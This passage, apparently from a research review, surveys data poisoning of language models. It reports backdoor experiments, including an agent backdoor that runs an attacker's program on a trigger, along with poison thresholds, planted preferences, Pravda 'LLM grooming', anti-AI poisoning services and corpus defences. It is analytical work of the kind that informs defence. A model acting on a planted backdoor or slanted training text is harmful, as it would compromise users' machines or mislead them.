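The largest corpus contained an average of one poisoned document per billion tokens, and the backdoor worked about as well as it did with the smallest corpus.

This makes sense because clean text doesn't contain the trigger. A model learns what follows the trigger only from the poisoned documents, and a billion pages about other subjects don't contradict them. More clean text gives the model more time to forget between poisoned documents, but larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for the forgetting.

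To check that the result wasn't peculiar to gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the share of poisoned text between 0.1% and 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. The models rarely switched without the trigger, and a poisoned model's accuracy on standard tests changed by at most one percentage point. Placing the poisoned examples early, halfway through or almost at the end of pretraining also made no difference, as long as the learning rate was the same.

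In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training set. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that takes actions using software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the training data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data.

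These thresholds apply only to particular set-ups. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Packing many poisoned examples into one training step also made each less effective, probably because the model needs several updates to learn the behaviour.

### When the share still matters

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does have to compete with the clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose. For a poison rate ε, the relative increase was roughly

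Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a is 1, halving the poison rate halves the damage, and if a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that a would normally be 2 if the model's best weights shifted smoothly as poison was added. The measured values weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. One possible reason is that rare examples carry a lot of the useful information in text, but the researchers present this as a hypothesis. They used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies, because a few hundred documents would hardly affect a model's general quality.

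False facts probably fall between these two cases. If three pages in a corpus give 1953 as the year the canal museum's lock flooded, an attacker can easily outnumber them with 250 pages that give 1954. But 250 false pages would probably do little to change the date a model learns for a famous battle that appears on 100,000 pages. The effect depends on the false pages' share of the text about that subject, which can be large even when their share of the whole corpus is tiny.

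Medicine has many such subjects. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in the Pile. Even a small amount could produce a model that might endanger patients, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety service. The researchers also counted medical terms in the Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. An attacker might therefore need much less text to mislead a model about an obscure drug than about high blood pressure.

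The poisoned text doesn't have to contain what the attacker wants the model to learn. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training text. They used a clean model to search for other text that would change the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, which is under 500,000 tokens for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens.

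The effect was faint but easy to detect. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether the secret response's tokens were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. In the strongest result, the probability of an unpoisoned model matching the secret so well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. A dataset's owner could use this method to find out whether somebody had trained a model on it. The method is less practical as an attack, because the poison looked like jumbled words, an ordinary quality classifier rejected all of it, and the attacker would have to know the target model's tokenizer and design.

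### What the 250-document experiment left out

Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, while some developers now use trillions. Nobody has published a test of whether 250 documents would still be enough in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, where they would make up about 0.000004% of the text, or one document per 40 billion tokens.

Developers also often train on far more text per parameter than Souly and colleagues, who used at most 40 tokens per parameter. BeyondWeb, for example, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tokens per parameter. The extra text could matter because training on clean text gradually weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the models switched to German less and less often, although the decline was slow and varied between runs.

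Gibberish is also one of the least harmful outputs an attacker could plant. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without post-training. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text with or without a backdoor, so researchers can't tell whether a backdoor has made it obey harmful requests. They tested for that kind of backdoor only in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

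The models with 250 poisoned documents never went through post-training. In a separate test, the team took models with the language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo its success rate fell below 30% after 100 examples. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would probably not choose the right examples.

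It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents matters or the number of poisoned tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain 3% as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. If tokens matter, an attacker who relied on comments might need thousands of them in the corpus.

### A backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a much more dangerous behaviour in agents that write commands for a user's computer to run. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time, so a single planted command could serve many purposes.

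The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent, training it on example answers, human preferences and automatically graded terminal tasks.

They compared two triggers. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text: file paths containing a certain company's name. An employee of that company could set off the backdoor by mentioning a file, with no further action by the attacker.

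Hu and colleagues gave each model about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, 32 times each. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. The table shows averages over three training runs after all post-training, with the range between runs in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 | Ordinary trigger, each attempt | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 |
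|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works gives a higher success rate than testing each request once, but it is a reasonable measure for an agent that many people use every day. The backdoor worked much better on some requests than on others. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 10.9% of attempts succeeded, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 51.9% of requests. If every attempt had the same 10.9% chance, the second figure would be 97.5%.

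Clean models never wrote the malicious command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers to requests without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

Post-training made the attack more effective. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, which taught the model the format for conversations and commands. Later stages hardly changed the rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training taught the agents how to use a terminal without correcting the planted association.

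The style of the poisoned text also mattered. When the team wrote the same amount in a different style, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate with the ordinary trigger was only 3.2%.

### Comparing the amounts in tokens

A poison rate of 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with the rare trigger and the 4-billion-parameter model, but had the resources for only one training run at each of these rates. Their results in the table count one or more successes in 32 attempts as a success.

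| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 100,000 | No clear effect after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 168,000 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 | Worked at every size, before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | Persisted after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command | 500,000 | 1.4% after post-training |
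| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command | 10 million | 0.8% after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command | 100 million | 20.0% after post-training |

Both studies of gibberish found a threshold somewhere between about 100,000 and 1 million tokens, even though their poisoned documents looked different and only Zhang and colleagues post-trained their models.

The malicious command needed far more poisoned text than gibberish did. Hu and colleagues stress that their backdoor persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. It did persist, since the models never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but a single attempt succeeded only 0.07% of the time. The command was harder to learn than gibberish because the agent had to reproduce it exactly in an unfamiliar setting.

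Hu and colleagues' attack failed at every model size they tested when it used only 250 documents. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because the 250 documents averaged only about 200 tokens each, or about 50,000 tokens in total, and even the gibberish attacks hadn't worked with so little text.

It is still uncertain whether agent backdoors also depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. In one run, 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model a success rate of 20.8% with the rare trigger. In another, the same number in a corpus of 100 billion tokens gave the 4-billion-parameter model a rate of 0.8%. The share may therefore matter, but results varied so much between otherwise identical runs that these two runs can't settle the question.

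### Planted preferences fade in post-training

Graf and colleagues tested a subtler attack with no trigger. They pretrained models on web text mixed with questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model new questions and compared the probabilities it assigned to two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means that the model always assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's chosen company.

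With 0.1% poison, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After the researchers post-trained the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, the poisoned model scored 54.0% and a clean one 51.3%. The table shows the difference from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Model | 0.001% poison, pretrained | 0.1% poison, pretrained | 0.1% poison, post-trained |
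|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Post-training removed most of the preference, and it removed more from the larger models. In the most natural-looking version of the poison, which had no labels marking questions and answers, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference fell from +18.2 to −0.3. The final differences are small, and the test used only 20 new questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence.

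At the 0.001% rate, larger models seem more vulnerable before post-training. But Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. It is fairer to compare models that saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens. About 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points at a rate of 0.01%, and about 280,000 shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points at a rate of 0.001%. This suggests that, for preferences too, the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data. But similar numbers didn't always produce such similar shifts. About 600,000 tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by 11.2.

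### Why does size strengthen one attack and weaken the other?

The agent backdoor became far more effective as models grew, while the planted preference mostly faded in larger models after post-training. The amount of poison can't explain this contrast. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used 100 million poisoned tokens at every model size, and in Graf and colleagues' experiment the larger models got more poison, which should have made the preference stronger.

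The most likely reason is that post-training mainly corrects errors the model makes on the examples used. A poisoned agent handles ordinary requests correctly, so post-training can leave its backdoor almost unchanged. A preference for Boeing has no trigger, so it can affect any answer that compares the two companies. Examples of careful, balanced answers would tend to weaken that preference, even if none mentioned aircraft.

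Several other results fit this explanation. The backdoor that produced gibberish did so only after a trigger, and it survived. Safety training covers harmful requests directly, and it removed the backdoor that made models obey them. Training a model to answer German questions in English also removed the backdoor that made it switch to German.

Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences without a trigger, but theirs persisted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used more poisoned text than Graf and colleagues and different post-training data, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

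Model size could then have two opposing effects. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also learn more from the post-training examples. This second effect can outweigh the first for a visible preference, but it matters little for a hidden backdoor, because the examples don't address the backdoor.

The agent results may also partly reflect ability. A very small model might learn the association but still often fail to write the exact command. Graf and colleagues didn't require the model to write anything. They only compared the probabilities of two finished answers.

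Other evidence on model size is mixed. Bouaziz and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to their indirect poison. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase in vulnerability with size only for the attack that made models repeat their prompts. Souly and colleagues mention earlier work in which backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but those researchers planted the backdoors after pretraining.

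Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because poisoning success was still rising with model size at 4 billion parameters. Their concern is reasonable, but frontier models also go through much more post-training than a research model of that size. A better test would plant both a backdoor and a preference in the same models, using equal numbers of poisoned tokens and the same post-training for every model. No published study appears to have done this at any model size.

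## Who is trying to influence future models, and has their text reached training data?

The people running a pro-Russian network of websites almost certainly want its articles to influence language models, and some opponents of AI openly feed false text to the crawlers that gather training data. Pages from both are in Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that these pages changed a trained model. The best evidence of influence concerns Chinese state news, which was written for human readers.

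News reports about such efforts often treat three claims as one: that somebody published the text, that it entered a training corpus, and that it changed a model trained on that corpus. In every case in the table, the text was clearly published. But a page found in Common Crawl may never be used to train a model, because Common Crawl is only an archive.

| Text | Where researchers found it | Effect on a trained model |
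|---|---|---|
| Pravda network (pro-Russian) | Common Crawl: about 40,000 English pages | Not shown |
| Poison Fountain (anti-AI) | Common Crawl: 14 documents | Not tested |
| Nepenthes (anti-AI) | Common Crawl: 495 documents; FineWeb: one page | Not tested |
| Paid press releases | Common Crawl | Llama 3.1 405B can recite details |
| Chinese state-coordinated news | CulturaX, a training dataset: 3.1 million documents | More pro-government answers in an experiment with Llama 2 13B |

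A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training or found it through a web search a moment earlier, so its answers alone can't show whether the claim reached training data.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that repost material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes it in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network started in April 2022, and the French agency Viginum traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anybody reads them, since one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month and the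 network's X accounts averaged 23 followers.

The network publishes a lot of text for very few readers, which suggests that the text is meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project uses the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that language models will pick it up. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". The network spreads Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard doesn't say that he runs it, so the evidence of the network's intentions is circumstantial.

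NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, and only four of those answers used the links to support a false claim.

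The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false claim, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it included a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. Their own study used only 13 questions, so its 416 answers are mostly repeats, and a few different questions could have changed the 5% result considerably.

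The researchers attribute the links to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. If a search for an obscure claim returns only Pravda pages, the chatbot has little else to use. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 responded to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 to questions that the team had matched to obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links.

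This explains well how the links got into the answers, but it is a weaker argument against manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles is well placed to fill data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody can create one on purpose. They also point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which is a reason to be wary of Dougan's boast.

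### What the 2026 audits found

The largest audit suggests that the problem is real but uncommon. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower for questions drawn from ordinary news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

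Two smaller studies found higher rates because they looked for weaknesses in the models. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. About one in six answers supported or reinforced the claims, and 52% directly refuted them. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, tested models on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers.

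| Audit | Answers | Questions about | Answers that supported or repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 15 false claims, often in leading or malicious wording | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Kremlin-linked claims, some very obscure | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Kremlin narratives and Ukraine news | Under 10% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 3,000 | One sanctioned outlet's claims | About 17% |
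| GDI | 256 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | About 70% |

These rates measure different things, so an average of them would mean little. A user who asks an ordinary question about the war is unlikely to get propaganda back, but the risk is much higher if they ask about an obscure rumour that only pro-Kremlin sites have covered.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian answers, compared with 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

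Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame this pattern on the way the assistants choose sources in Russian. Data voids don't explain it well, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Citations of those sources also didn't become more common as the election approached, as they might have in a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual despite the sources, so a citation count overstates how often a voter would have been misled.

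### Retrieval explains most of the chatbot evidence

When a chatbot links to a web page, it has usually found the page by searching. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly burning an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its audit in March, so the article was too new to have been in the model's training text.

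Retrieved state media can change a model's answer without changing its weights. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes and had software fetch articles from a particular country's state media. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers.

In a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The summaries may have done worse because they depend more heavily on the search results, though the test wasn't designed to show this.

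None of this rules out an effect through training. A model could learn a claim from its training corpus and then find a page that repeats it when it searches. To distinguish the effects of training from those of search, researchers can ask the same model the questions again with search switched off, or look for the text in the corpus.

### Pravda pages in the archive

DFRLab found that Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a complete list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

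The 40,000 Pravda pages are a tiny part of Common Crawl, which adds about two billion pages a month, and filters would remove many of them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* sampled raw Common Crawl pages and found that 28.1% were in English and 8.7% of the whole sample passed FineWeb's filters. FineWeb keeps only English, so roughly 31% of the English pages passed. If Pravda pages passed at the same rate, about 12,000 of the 40,000 would remain. The true number could be much lower, because the network publishes many copies of the same stories and deduplication removes copies.

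DFRLab expects Pravda's articles to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is too confident, because the 250-document result it cites was for planting a backdoor. Changing a model's answers about Ukraine is different, since the training data also contains an enormous amount of other reporting on the subject. Pravda's articles might have more effect on obscure claims or in smaller languages, where there is less other reporting.

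DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B had learned older propaganda by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could write the rest. It couldn't run this test on Pravda text. It needed a large pretrained model without post-training, and the one it used has a cutoff of December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles.

The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which falsely claimed that the US ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the same test found no memorised text from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them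 without memorising them.

So RT's text, or copies of it, very probably reached Llama's training corpus, but that doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers. A model can reproduce a false article and also explain why it is false, as it could with a famous hoax.

### Opponents of AI training

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. A website's owner can forward AI crawlers' requests to the service, so a crawler requesting a canal museum's page would receive an invented technical manual instead. Unlike the Pravda network's operators, Poison Fountain's developer says openly that the output is meant to poison training data.

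Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for security research, collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026 for *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Three of the researchers read a sample of 322 responses and found at least one defect in 68.0%. The most common defect was broken logic, and many documents misused real programming tools or stated false facts. One sports report mentioned the "Fort Worth Astros", a baseball team that doesn't exist. One piece of code had valid syntax but did the opposite of what it should at a key step.

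This service's code passed the public pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code model, 93.6% of the time, and 65.2% of the audited code that passed was defective. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8% of the service's prose, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. Hugging Face's classifier for educational text gave the prose a slightly higher average score than real FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14), probably because the prose resembles technical documentation. The researchers also asked six language models to find the defects, and none agreed well with the human readers.

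The code result needs a caveat, because StarCoder2's developers took their code from public repositories, not web pages. Somebody would have to upload Poison Fountain's code to a site such as GitHub before it could enter a dataset like theirs. A tool called Slopinator already automates the uploading, but the researchers didn't measure how much poisoned code is on such sites.

Crawler traps are mainly meant to waste crawler operators' time and money. Nepenthes sends a crawler into an endless maze of linked pages and delivers them slowly. A simple program generates the text by copying word patterns from real prose, so the sentences are plausible for a few words at a time. Iocaine's pages contain mostly strings of words, titles and links. The CISPA researchers crawled a local copy of Iocaine and stopped after 1,500 requests, when it had given them 5,053 further addresses to visit. A comparable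 ordinary site ran out of new pages after 395 requests.

To find out whether real crawlers had stored such text, the researchers checked eight addresses that Reddit users had named as sources of it. Common Crawl's six snapshots from January to June 2026 together contained 564 distinct documents from three of the eight addresses.

| Source | Captures in Common Crawl | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
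| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 179 | 55 |

The other five had left nothing, often for mundane reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, and another showed its text only after a browser ran the page's scripts. All three successful sources belonged to the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list wasn't in the archive at all. The researchers also found 4,353 documents on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but didn't count them because nobody had disclosed those sites on Reddit.

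The real total may therefore be higher, but the movement looks small. Only 151 of the 3,312 anti-AI actions the researchers identified in Reddit posts involved data poisoning. On the forum devoted to Poison Fountain, the developer wrote more than half of the posts with a known author.

The researchers found one trap page in FineWeb. It almost certainly came from the Nepenthes maze, because its time stamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in the two 2025 snapshots they searched, and the researchers' own copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so they would expect about one to survive. Captures of Poison Fountain pages are too recent to be in the version of FineWeb they checked.

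The study didn't train a model on any of this text. A single page of nonsense among hundreds of millions almost certainly has no effect on a model. Fourteen Poison Fountain documents probably have no effect either, because random mistakes about sport and software don't reinforce each other as a backdoor's documents do. Poison Fountain has a better chance of affecting a model with code for little-used software, because there are few correct examples to compete with.

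### Companies that want recommendations

Companies have an obvious motive to publish pages that make chatbots recommend their products. But there doesn't seem to be a public case in which a company planted such pages and researchers then showed that a model had learned from its training data to favour the product.

The closest thing to a documented case of such text reaching training data is a set of paid press releases in DFRLab's audit. They appeared on sites linked to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Common Crawl stored most Glassbridge pages without their text, which loads through scripts, but it stored the press releases in full because they were ordinary web pages. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the name of a company from one of the press releases, the model reliably supplied the company's phone number and web address.

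DFRLab had the model continue a text from its weights alone, so search can't explain this result. It is good evidence that paid promotional text can pass a large developer's filters and that a model can retain some of it. However, a model that can reproduce a company's phone number won't necessarily recommend the company, and DFRLab didn't test recommendations. The releases also date from before 2024 and were probably written for journalists and search engines.

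A company that wants quick results has more reason to aim at retrieval than at training data. A page that ranks well in search can affect a chatbot's answers within days, while one meant for training takes months to reach users, if it gets into the corpus at all. The effect of training may also not last, since the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted for companies such as Boeing mostly faded in post-training.

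### Influence that nobody planned

State media can influence a model even if the state never thought about AI. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this with Chinese news that the government had scripted or selected. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset based on Common Crawl, for documents that shared long runs of words with this news. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

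Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. People and other websites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked the known government and news sites would have missed most of the documents.

The team tested the effect of such text by giving Llama 2 13B more pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or random web pages. They then applied ordinary English post-training and asked the models about Chinese politics. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered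 that it is not and referred to "people's democracy".

This experiment covers the step missing from the Pravda and Poison Fountain studies, without retrieval. But it probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in a normal corpus, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before and the new articles came at the end of its pretraining instead of being mixed in with everything else. Waight and colleagues call the experiment an imperfect approximation of changing a large model's training data.

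The evidence on commercial models is consistent with the experiment but less direct. The models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from the state-coordinated news, which suggests that they had trained on it. Nine people who didn't know the purpose of the comparison also read answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases, according to the study's website. Chinese text unrelated to the state could also be more favourable to China, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of state media. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom, but this is a correlation. Waight and colleagues say that no single piece of their evidence is decisive.

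Li and colleagues believe that state media's influence on language models has so far been unintentional. They extracted 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb datasets and sorted the outlets by whether the state controls what they publish. In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold because the publishers had opted out of crawling. By opting out, these publishers may be unintentionally increasing the influence of controlled outlets.

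The 93% is a share of a small total, since state media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. Part of the rise also comes from relabeling. The database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the US government's own broadcasters as controlled in 2025, and with the 2022 labels the share rises from 33% to 82%. Smaller languages are a greater concern. State media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and in both languages more than half of the state media pages came from controlled outlets.

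Writing about AI can also affect models without anyone intending it. This is probably why gpt-oss-120b gives the wrong cutoff date for itself. A more serious worry is that stories and essays about AI systems deceiving people could teach a model to expect that it will do the same. The Llama 2 experiment makes this somewhat more plausible, because a few thousand documents with a consistent slant changed how the model described China's government. But describing a government is different from deceiving a user, and post-training deals with honesty much more directly than with Chinese politics. A convincing test has to pretrain otherwise identical models on different amounts of writing about misbehaving AI, then compare how they act after post-training.

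## What protects a training corpus, and would an earlier cutoff help?

Developers can keep out many altered pages and much of the AI-written text, but no current method reliably detects false claims or backdoors written in ordinary prose. An earlier cutoff excludes everything published after it, including harmful text that filters would miss. But it also leaves the model without newer information, and poisoned text published before the cutoff can remain in the corpus.

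### Checks for altered pages

Cryptographic hashes let a dataset's users discard any picture that has changed since the creators listed its address, but this also discards pictures with harmless changes such as resizing. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a different picture that matches the original's hash. No hash helps if the attacker altered the page before the dataset's creators recorded it.

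On Wikipedia, copying articles in random order would stop attackers from timing an edit just before the copy, so they would have to keep it up for the whole copying period. Editors of the English Wikipedia take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if copying took 24 hours, random order would protect roughly

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles. Waiting would help too. Of the vandalism that editors undo, they catch about half within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding each copy back for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would therefore leave about a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute wait. Both estimates assume that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit, and both rely on volunteers who read new edits. Most websites have nobody doing that.

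For the rest of the web, Graf and colleagues propose comparing snapshots of the same page and flagging those where new comments have appeared. A similar comparison could reveal an abandoned site that has returned with a new owner and subject. But about a third of the addresses in the August 2026 snapshot were new to Common Crawl, so they have no earlier version to compare. Ordinary pages also gain comments all the time, and nobody has measured how many false alarms this would cause.

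### Comments and source records

The simplest protection against planted comments is to remove all comments when extracting the text. Graf and colleagues found comments on only 3.4% of pages, so most pages would lose nothing, but forums would lose a lot because their content is users' posts. A less drastic option is to filter comments separately from the page, so that a planted comment can't pass the filter just because it sits on a well-written page. Website owners can also require accounts and limit how fast people post. Many sites with comments run on WordPress, so a change to WordPress would reach a lot of them. Graf and colleagues suggest these measures but haven't tested them.

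Source records list where each document came from, including the snapshot and, for synthetic text, the model that wrote it. They don't detect poison, but when somebody later discovers a bad site, they help the developer find out which models trained on it.

Hu and colleagues suggest using such information in advance, by preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. The drawback is that useful text can also get less weight, because the least-linked 90% of domains hold about two fifths of the pages with usable text, according to Visokay and colleagues. Those sites probably also hold much of the rare material that model collapse threatens. Copying also weakens the method, since most of the Chinese state-coordinated news in CulturaX came from sites that had copied it.

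The records that developers publish are much less detailed. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl but describes the sites OpenAI's own crawler visited only by type, such as "legal and government resources". A researcher who finds a poisoned site can't tell from the summary whether the model trained on it.

### Why filters miss fluent false text

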